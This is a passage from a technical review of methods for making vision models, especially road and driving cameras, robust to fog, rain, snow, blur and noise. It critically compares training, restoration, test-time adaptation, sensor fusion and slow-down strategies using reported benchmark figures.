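With ρ = 1, the CVaR version is ordinary training on randomly perturbed images, and as ρ approaches zero, it approaches worst-case training. An intermediate ρ is meant to avoid sacrificing clean accuracy for robustness to perturbations that almost never occur.

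Robey tested probabilistically robust learning on CIFAR-10 and two sets of digit images, using small random changes to the pixels. These changes don't resemble fog or motion blur, so the experiments are weak evidence about natural corruptions. But the objective would work with any distribution that a developer can sample, including one based on weather records.

Quantile risk minimisation trains a model to minimise a high quantile of the loss across whole environments, such as cameras or days. This is closer to what an operator of road cameras would want, since a model could be trained to do well on 95% of mornings. However, if the training data contains only three or four environments, estimating the 95th percentile is mostly extrapolation.

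### Causal training

#### Generated and counterfactual images

A counterfactual pair shows the same scene under two conditions, such as with and without fog. Since only the fog differs, the developer can penalise the model for giving different answers. The consistency term in AugMix works the same way but uses artificial alterations instead of weather.

Robey replaces hand-written alterations with networks that learn to change an image from one natural condition to another. His method either picks the new condition at random or searches for the one that causes the highest loss, then trains the classifier on the altered images. His tests include CURE-TSR, a dataset of traffic signs under difficult conditions, and some apply a change learned on one dataset to another.

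Such a network can learn from a few hundred snowy photographs to add snow to every sign in the training set. This is useful for rare conditions, but the network can't learn a condition for which it has no examples. It may also change the sign along with the weather, which would violate the condition set out by Ilse and colleagues.

#### Invariance across environments

Other methods compare several training environments to find features that are predictive in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) seeks features for which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in loss between environments.

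The strongest result for these methods comes from the coloured digits. The task is to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour predicts the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on colour, and its accuracy fell from 87.4% in training to 17.1% in the test. IRM reached 66.9% in the test and REx reached 68.7%.

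The selected augmentations did better still, at 74.1%, even though Ilse and colleagues chose them without using the test environment and the settings for IRM and REx had been tuned on it. On PACS, IRM scored 70.7% and REx 71.1%, compared with 67.1% for ordinary training and 74.9% for random colour changes. Invariance training can therefore help a great deal against one strong misleading clue, but a simple augmentation did better in both comparisons, where the developers could guess what would change.

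These methods also can't show which clues survive a natural corruption such as fog if none of the training environments contains it. Comparing environments could be informative if one is foggier than the others, as might happen with cameras in different valleys, but the coloured digits and PACS don't test this.

### Preserving robust features in the early layers

Two papers from August 2026, by the same group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, change the network's early layers, which detect simple features such as edges and colours. The first, *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), compared the features that networks compute from clean and corrupted copies of the same images. In the early layers, the two sets were most similar near the start of training and then gradually diverged.

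Two proposed methods aim to preserve this early similarity. Early-Phase Stabilization stops training the early layers after a few epochs (passes through the training data) while the later layers continue. Asymmetric Weight Reversion saves the early layers' weights at one point, restores them later, and then trains those layers very slowly. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with Early-Phase Stabilization and to 43.1% with Asymmetric Weight Reversion.

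The gains are more convincing than the explanation for them. When Yang and colleagues varied the point at which a ResNet-18's early layers stop learning, accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly as that point moved from epoch 0 to epoch 40. Freezing the layers at epoch 0 also beat ordinary training, even though it leaves them with their random starting values, before training could have made them robust. The benefit may come simply from preventing the early layers from adapting too closely to clean images. High similarity early in training is also ambiguous, since a layer that responded identically to every image would be perfectly stable but useless for telling images apart.

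In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang and colleagues study individual "pathways", each computing one feature of the image. They divide the change that a corruption causes in a feature by the change it causes in the image, and count features with a low ratio as robust. Deeper layers have a smaller share of robust features. During the first few epochs, their method saves the set of early-layer pathways that responds most similarly to clean and corrupted images, with some preference for later epochs. It then keeps the more robust half, replaces the other half with flipped, transposed or rearranged copies of the pathways it kept, and continues normal training.

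The method lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 72.4, but clean accuracy also fell, from 75.7% to 74.5%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this trade-off is consistent. The method adds almost nothing to training time and nothing to running time.

The gains were much smaller in real weather. The table shows how the method changed the mIoU of six segmentation models on artificially corrupted street scenes (Cityscapes-C) and on ACDC's photographs of fog, rain, snow and night:

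| Model | Change on Cityscapes-C | Change on ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| PSPNet | +3.5 | +1.6 |
| Mask2Former | +6.3 | −0.2 |
| CCNet | +4.0 | −0.3 |
| DANet | +4.0 | +0.1 |
| GCNet | +3.5 | +3.8 |

The average gain was about 4 points on synthetic corruptions and less than 1 in real conditions. Even GCNet's 3.8-point gain could mostly reflect variation between training runs, since the ordinary GCNet scores 36.3 on ACDC in this paper but 38.9 in the paper on early robustness. The early-robustness paper also reports small gains on ACDC, 0.1 points for DeepLabV3+ and 0.7 for GCNet. This evidence gives developers of road cameras little reason to adopt either method.

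### Pretraining and scale

The results in *Suppress and Diversify* also allow a comparison between a specialised method and more general improvements. A modern recipe means stronger augmentation and better optimisation settings:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, standard recipe | 71.4% | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| MobileNetV2, modern recipe | 72.1% | 86.1 | 82.0 |
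| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-50, standard recipe with Suppress and Diversify | 74.5% | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 84.0% | 53.6 | 53.1 |

For ResNet-50, the modern recipe improved mCE by more than twice as much as the specialised method and raised clean accuracy instead of lowering it. Replacing ResNet-50 with the larger and newer ConvNeXt-base improved mCE by another 12.9 points. But the modern recipe hardly changed the ImageNet-C score of MobileNetV2, a small network. A network may need enough capacity to benefit from a better recipe, which matters for cars and phones that can run only small models.

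The effect of pretraining on more data is harder to assess, because the leading models also differ from older ones in size and training method. The strong results for DINOv2 and DINOv3 suggest that pretraining helps, but they don't show how much data, size and training method each contribute.

Scale alone doesn't guarantee robustness. Corruption generally moved the embeddings of larger CLIP models more than those of smaller ones, and Taori and colleagues found only small gains from more diverse training data.

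A fair experiment would train the same network on two equally large image collections, one of them without foggy, blurred or noisy images. Without it, we can't tell how much of the robustness comes from seeing corruptions and how much from learning better features in general. Starting from a strong pretrained model is still the best-supported choice for most developers, since it tends to improve accuracy on clean images as well, but they should base the choice on tests in their own conditions.

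### Whether augmentation can cover the tail

Critics of augmentation point out that nobody can list every rare condition in advance. For example, Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects at a carnival parade even if they have never seen confetti before, and a driving system should be able to do the same. Corruptions can also occur together. Twenty types, each either absent or present at one of five severities, give 6²⁰ combinations, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Results from Ilse and colleagues show that training on every available alteration at once isn't a solution either.

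But augmentation may not need to cover every condition. When Mintun trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise was almost absent from the mixture. So a few relevant examples can be enough, and they can also help with similar corruptions. This doesn't hold for every model and training objective, since RobustCLEVR found mixed results with corruptions in about 1% of the training images.

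Large datasets include some rare conditions without anyone having to list them. If a condition occurs in one image in 10,000, ImageNet's 1.2 million training images contain about 120 examples, and a collection of 142 million, as large as DINOv2's, contains about 14,200. But if two such conditions are independent, the larger collection contains only one or two images with both. The true numbers for road conditions may be lower, since people seldom post blurred pictures of foggy roads at night online. Augmentation can produce any number of such combinations, but only from conditions that someone has thought to include.

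Models' success on LAION-C's unfamiliar distortions is the best evidence that they can withstand corruptions they haven't trained on. It doesn't show that these models would recognise a pedestrian through confetti or a cracked lens, and no training method can enable a model to recognise a sign that fog has hidden completely.

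## Correcting for corruptions while the system runs

A running system can respond to conditions its training didn't cover. It can change the camera settings, restore the image before recognition, adjust the model, or use earlier frames and other sensors. If none of these is enough, it can slow down or hand control to a person. Some of these responses help only if the corruption lasts for many frames, and several can reduce accuracy on clear images.

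### Choosing camera settings for the model

Automatic exposure aims for a picture that looks right to people. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* describes Lens, a method that looks for the setting that suits the classifier. The camera photographs the scene at several combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, and the classifier processes every picture. Lens keeps the picture with the highest confidence, which is the largest probability that the classifier gives to any class. This requires no labels and no extra training. The table gives accuracy on the two sets of studio photographs, averaged over 12 classifiers:

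| Choice of setting | Photos of a screen | Photos of prints |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Best fixed setting | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture, chosen using the labels | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens scored about 26 points higher than automatic exposure in both cases. On prints, it beat the best fixed setting by only 1.5 points, although finding that setting also required the test labels.

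Lens assumes that the scene and the light stay the same while the camera takes the whole series. All 27 settings take 2.41 seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 60 metres. Using only the 18 fastest settings takes 0.16 seconds, or 4 metres. With ResNet-18, this shortcut barely lowered accuracy on screens but reduced it from 34.6% to 25.1% on prints, probably because dim prints need long exposures. The reported times equal the sum of the exposure times, so they apparently leave out the time a camera needs to change its settings. Because Lens selects pictures by the classifier's confidence, it can also choose one that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

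*ADEPT* (Kim, Yang and Kim, 2026) avoids the series of photographs. Its robot estimates distances from a single camera while it moves. For training, the researchers recorded similar views at 16 combinations of exposure and gain (electronic amplification), and used measured distances to find the best picture of each view. A small network learned to predict how much any other picture's depth map would differ from the best picture's. In operation, this network scores each frame as it arrives. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between observations, uses up to 48 recent scores to choose the next exposure and gain. Fixed rules also limit the exposure to 16 milliseconds when the robot moves fast and 8 when it spins.

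The average relative error in depth was 14.6% lower than with automatic exposure and 10.0% lower than with the best earlier controller. However, each frame took 298 milliseconds instead of 206, and the error score doesn't account for this delay. The controller also depends on a light level (bright, normal or dark) that a person assigned. At the robot's frame rate, 48 scores cover about 14 seconds, so old scores are useful only if conditions change slowly.

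Both methods can find a better compromise between blur and noise, but no exposure setting removes fog.

### Restoring the image before recognition

Restoration tries to reverse the mechanism that damaged the image, as the networks that repaired altered digits did. For the optical model of fog, the exact inverse is

R = (I − A × (1 − t)) / t

where I is the foggy image, R the clear one, A the colour of the fog and t the share of contrast that survives. Dividing by t also enlarges any noise. At a visibility of 80 metres, noise on a sign 10 metres away grows by a factor of about 1.5. At 100 metres, t is only 0.024, so the whole range from black to white takes up about six of the 256 brightness levels, and noise grows by a factor of about 42. A restoration network can only guess the missing detail from its training images.

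Pham (2026), in *TaskGuard*, gives examples in which restoring an image helped a detector and others in which it did harm. Removing noise from one photograph let the detector find three objects that it had missed. Removing rain from another changed a correct "cow" into a more confident but wrong "horse", and removing real rain from a third led to the detection of a car that wasn't there. Pham also restored 2,400 artificially corrupted images, each with a network built for its type of corruption. In 18.1% of cases, the detector then missed more objects or had a lower F1, a score that combines missed objects and false detections.

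TaskGuard decides whether to use each restored image. Its main clue is an estimate of the benefit,

benefit ≈ −g · (restored image − original image)

where g is the gradient of the detector's loss with respect to the original pixels. The true labels are unknown in operation, so TaskGuard calculates g as if the detections on the restored image were correct. This is a weakness, because an invented car then counts as a real one. A regression combines the estimate with other measurements, such as the change in confidence. After training only on noisy images, TaskGuard reduced the share of harmful cases on blur, synthetic rain and defocus from 18.3% to 11.6%. It kept 98.8% of the average precision, a standard detection score, that the detector reached when Pham restored every image.

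On real rain, Pham reports that TaskGuard avoided 97.9% of the restorations that raised the detector's loss. This figure is less informative than it looks because TaskGuard accepted only 8 of 198 restorations, and accepting eight at random would have avoided about 96% of the harmful ones. Restoring every image raised average precision from 0.358 to 0.382. The eight accepted restorations preserved 78% of that gain, but chance strongly affects a result from so few images.

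Image generators can reconstruct heavily damaged scenes, but they can also invent more. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor*, used a diffusion model to give each frame neutral, even lighting before detection. These are F1 scores on simulated street scenes, for a detector trained on clear daylight:

| Condition | Original frames | Relit frames |
|---|---|---|
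| Fog | 0.681 | 0.855 |
| Rain | 0.904 | 0.871 |
| Overcast | 0.942 | 0.866 |
| Sunset | 0.927 | 0.864 |

Relighting greatly improved detection in fog but worsened it in all other conditions. The relit scores are nearly identical, which suggests that errors introduced by the diffusion model limit this detector to about 0.86 whatever the weather. The diffusion model also altered lettering, which could be dangerous for a system that reads speed limits. Relighting took about 62 milliseconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels about 1.6 metres.

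Xu and colleagues therefore propose to start relighting only when the highest detection confidence in a frame falls below 0.3, and to stop when it rises above 0.5. One clearly visible car would keep relighting off even if fog hid a pedestrian, while an empty road could switch it on unnecessarily. They tested this trigger only on recorded data, so it never controlled the simulated car, yet they report 23.4 collisions per lap with the trigger and 30.4 with continuous relighting at sunset. Elsewhere they report 19.4 for continuous relighting at sunset, so we can't tell from these figures whether the trigger makes driving safer.

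Results from other tasks are mixed too. In *CoRE-UIR* (2026), restoring synthetically damaged aerial images recovered 75.7% of the detection accuracy lost to the damage. *Restore What Matters* (2026) shows a case where restoring a face blurred by turbulent air made it look better but match the right person less well. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that training a drone detector on foggy images was more reliable than removing the fog, and that restoration helped most when the detector had not seen fog in training. Augmenting the training data is therefore the better first choice if developers can retrain the detector.

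Restoration can work on a single image, so the corruption doesn't have to persist, but it must resemble one that the restoration network has learned to remove.

### Adapting the model to incoming images

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using the unlabelled images it receives. The simplest version changes only the statistics in batch-normalisation layers. These layers subtract a mean μ from each internal feature and divide the result by a standard deviation σ. Both values normally come from the training images, so they no longer fit if fog changes the features.

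Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, combine the old statistics with those of n new images:

μ = [N / (N + n)] × μ_train + [n / (N + n)] × μ_new

σ² = [N / (N + n)] × σ²_train + [n / (N + n)] × σ²_new

N is the number of images the training statistics count for. Suppose a feature averaged 5 in training and averages 2 in fog, and N is 16. After one foggy image the estimate is about 4.8, and after 32 it is 3.0. With a smaller N, the estimate adapts faster but depends more on the content of a few images.

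This change improved a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2 with many images and to 71.4 with just one. Benz, Zhang and colleagues similarly found in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) that about 32 images were enough for a large gain. But these are old results for networks trained on ImageNet alone. For the largest network that Schneider and colleagues tested, pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, adaptation worsened mCE from 45.7 to 47.3. Networks without batch normalisation, which include many vision transformers, can't use this method.

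#### Entropy minimisation

Tent, a method from 2021, also changes some of the model's learned parameters. It processes each batch of B images as follows:

1. Normalise the features with the mean and variance of the batch.
2. Calculate the average entropy of the predictions, L = −(1/B) × Σᵢ Σ_c p(c | xᵢ) × log p(c | xᵢ), where c runs over the classes.
3. Take one gradient step that lowers L, changing only the scale and shift that each normalisation layer applies to its features.
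4. Keep the new values for the next batch.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If the model gives "50" a probability of 0.6 and "60" a probability of 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. It falls to 0.33 if the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, whether or not the sign shows 50. A model can reach the lowest possible entropy, zero, by labelling every image "50" with complete certainty, a failure called collapse.

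In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), Guha Majumdar and Saha compared these methods on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. The table gives average accuracy at three of the five severities:

| Severity | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Most of the gain came from the new statistics. Tent added about one point on average, and EATA, a variant that ignores uncertain predictions, added almost nothing. Guha Majumdar and Saha don't consider the ranking of the three methods established, because their confidence intervals overlap. But Tent had the highest average at every severity, and since all three methods ran on the same images, comparing their differences directly would be more informative than checking whether the intervals overlap.

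Tent raised accuracy by 28 points on noise but only 5 on weather. Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast and focus, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate. A batch of 200 images probably gives a less precise estimate of the statistics than the whole training set, which matters most when there is little corruption to correct.

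#### When adaptation fails

These tests suited adaptation because each batch had 200 images with the same corruption, from a test set with equal numbers of every class. Much smaller batches can make accuracy collapse. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark where the corruption gradually changes, its own method was 25.6% accurate with batches of four images and 6.5% with batches of two. With single images, the methods designed for such changing conditions scored about 0.1%, close to chance. The paper suggests collecting images until there are enough to adapt. A camera recording 30 frames a second collects 32 images in about a second, but they will show almost the same scene.

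Class imbalance is normal on the road. If nearly every object in a batch is a lorry, the normalisation statistics computed from it describe lorries as well as fog, and normalisation may remove features that distinguish lorries from cars. Similarly, if half of a batch comes from inside a tunnel and half from the fog outside, the average statistics may fit neither half. *MixTTA* (2026) addresses imbalanced classes, single images and mixed corruptions by mixing information across feature channels. Its best average accuracy under severe class imbalance was 43.6%.

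Adaptation can also fail with ordinary batches. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that Tent did worse than no adaptation on some ImageNet-C corruptions, including snow and frost. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* tested three adaptation methods on a ResNet-18 with real photographs taken using automatic exposure. All three lowered accuracy on photographs of screens, from 39.2% to 30.7–34.2%, but raised it on photographs of prints, from 13.1% to 15.8–20.0%.

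One protection is to detect collapse and restore the original model. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) stores one representative of each class and checks how the adapted model classifies them. A healthy model with 1,000 classes assigns 0.1% of the representatives to each class. If more than 25% go to a single class, the method restores the original weights. Counting the predictions on incoming images would be less reliable, because a model used with a motorway camera may correctly predict "lorry" hundreds of times in a row. The check does not detect a model that spreads its errors over many classes.

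Adaptation depends on a corruption lasting long enough for the system to collect images, adapt to them, and then benefit. Ten minutes of fog is long enough, but a splash of water on the lens may be gone before the system has adapted. The system may then process clear images with settings meant for a wet lens until it adapts again or resets.

### Using earlier frames and other sensors

An earlier frame may show what the current one hides. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, use this to repair bird's-eye-view maps, which combine several cameras' images into a map of the road seen from above. RESBev works on the internal features from which the model produces the map:

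1. A predictor takes the previous repaired features and the car's own movement and estimates the current features, f_pred.
2. The model calculates the features of the current, corrupted images, f_corrupt.
3. An attention layer uses f_pred to select matching information from f_corrupt.
4. A learned weight α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of this information to add: f_repaired = f_pred + α × Attention(f_pred, f_corrupt).

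Zhuo and colleagues tested RESBev on street scenes from six cameras. They trained it with fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two adversarial attacks, but never with snow. The table gives the IoU for vehicles, averaged over three severities of snow:

| Model | Clean images | Snow | Snow with RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 10.3 | 28.4 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 17.4 | 33.7 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 16.1 | 32.1 |
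| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 28.1 | 38.9 |

All four models improved greatly, although SimpleBEV recovered less than half of its loss. RESBev did not reduce accuracy on clean images, and it slowed BEVFormer only from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second. But even 2.7 frames per second is slow, because a car at 90 km/h travels more than 9 metres between frames.

The snow was simulated with random flakes and lower contrast. Real snow also covers lane markings and parked cars, and earlier frames wouldn't show these any better.

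Scores with RESBev also hardly depend on how bad the current images are. From the mildest to the heaviest snow, LSS's score fell from 17.7 to 4.8 on its own but only from 28.4 to 28.3 with RESBev. With RESBev, LSS also scored about 28.4 in fog, darkness and excess brightness. RESBev therefore seems to rely mostly on its prediction from earlier frames. A separate test with LSS supports this, since the predictor alone scored 26.7 and adding the current images raised the score to only 29.0. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor can't foresee sudden events such as a car entering the scene. A good average over all vehicles could therefore hide failures on those that appear suddenly, which may be the vehicles that matter most for braking.

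In a test with snow in all 50 consecutive frames, the score fell only from 28.4 to 27.8, even though prediction from old frames should become less useful as a corruption continues. The small drop is encouraging but hard to reconcile with the weak influence of the current images, because new vehicles must have appeared. Separate scores for newly visible vehicles would help explain the result.

Another sensor can provide fresh information for as long as it works, but the system needs a measure of how reliable each sensor is. Suppose a camera estimates that a car is 40 metres away and LiDAR estimates 50. Weighting the two equally gives 45 metres. If fog has raised the camera's typical error to 8 metres while the LiDAR's is 1 metre, and the system has these figures, it can weight each estimate by one over its squared error, which gives 49.8 metres.

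The experiments with RESBev also show that a second sensor doesn't guarantee robustness. BEVFusion combines cameras with LiDAR, but its overall detection score fell from 70.9 to 51.9 with added snow which, as Zhuo and colleagues describe it, apparently affects only the camera images. Real fog degrades both sensors, and the LiDAR may lose more of its signal than the cameras do.

### Recognising untested conditions and slowing down

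If the system can't correct an image, it should at least recognise that its output may be unreliable. One option is to compare the features of incoming images with those from training. If a feature is roughly normally distributed, the squared Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, is

W² = (μ_train − μ_new)² + (σ_train − σ_new)²

Schneider and colleagues averaged a normalised version of this distance over all layers and found that it rose with the error rate on ImageNet-C. After they fitted a line for one type of corruption, the distance predicted accuracy to within 1 or 2 points on average. When they applied that line to other corruptions in the same category, such as noise or weather, the predictions were off by around 5 to 15 points. The calculation used many images with the same corruption and severity, so it suits slow changes, such as dirt building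 up on a lens, better than a single bad frame.

Scores designed to detect unfamiliar images one at a time can do worse than the classifier's own confidence. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, the values of four such scores overlapped heavily between correct and incorrect predictions. Using them to choose the camera setting for a ResNet-18 gave at most 53.4% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the classifier's confidence. But high confidence alone shouldn't reassure a safety engineer, as the confident "horse" prediction shows.

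When corruption is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can also be false. If one frame in 1,000 is too degraded to use, and a monitor detects 95% of these frames but also flags 1% of the usable ones, fewer than one alarm in ten is correct. Requiring 30 alarms in a row removes most isolated mistakes, but at 30 frames per second this takes a second, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 25 metres. The system also cannot react to any corruption shorter than a second.

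After a reliable alarm, the car can reduce its speed until it can stop within the distance at which it still detects obstacles. For speed v, reaction time T and braking deceleration a, the stopping distance is

D = v × T + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 90 km/h needs about 65 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. If fog reduces the detection distance to 40 metres, the highest safe speed is about 69 km/h. The calculation works however long the fog lasts, but it requires a measured detection distance for each fog density. NHTSA has asked Tesla to provide this kind of record.

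Handing over to a driver requires an earlier warning. If the driver needs five seconds to take control, the car covers another 125 metres at 90 km/h. An alert immediately before impact, as in some of the crashes NHTSA reviewed, therefore comes too late for the driver to take over. The driver may also see no farther through the fog than the camera does, so the car should start slowing before the driver takes over.
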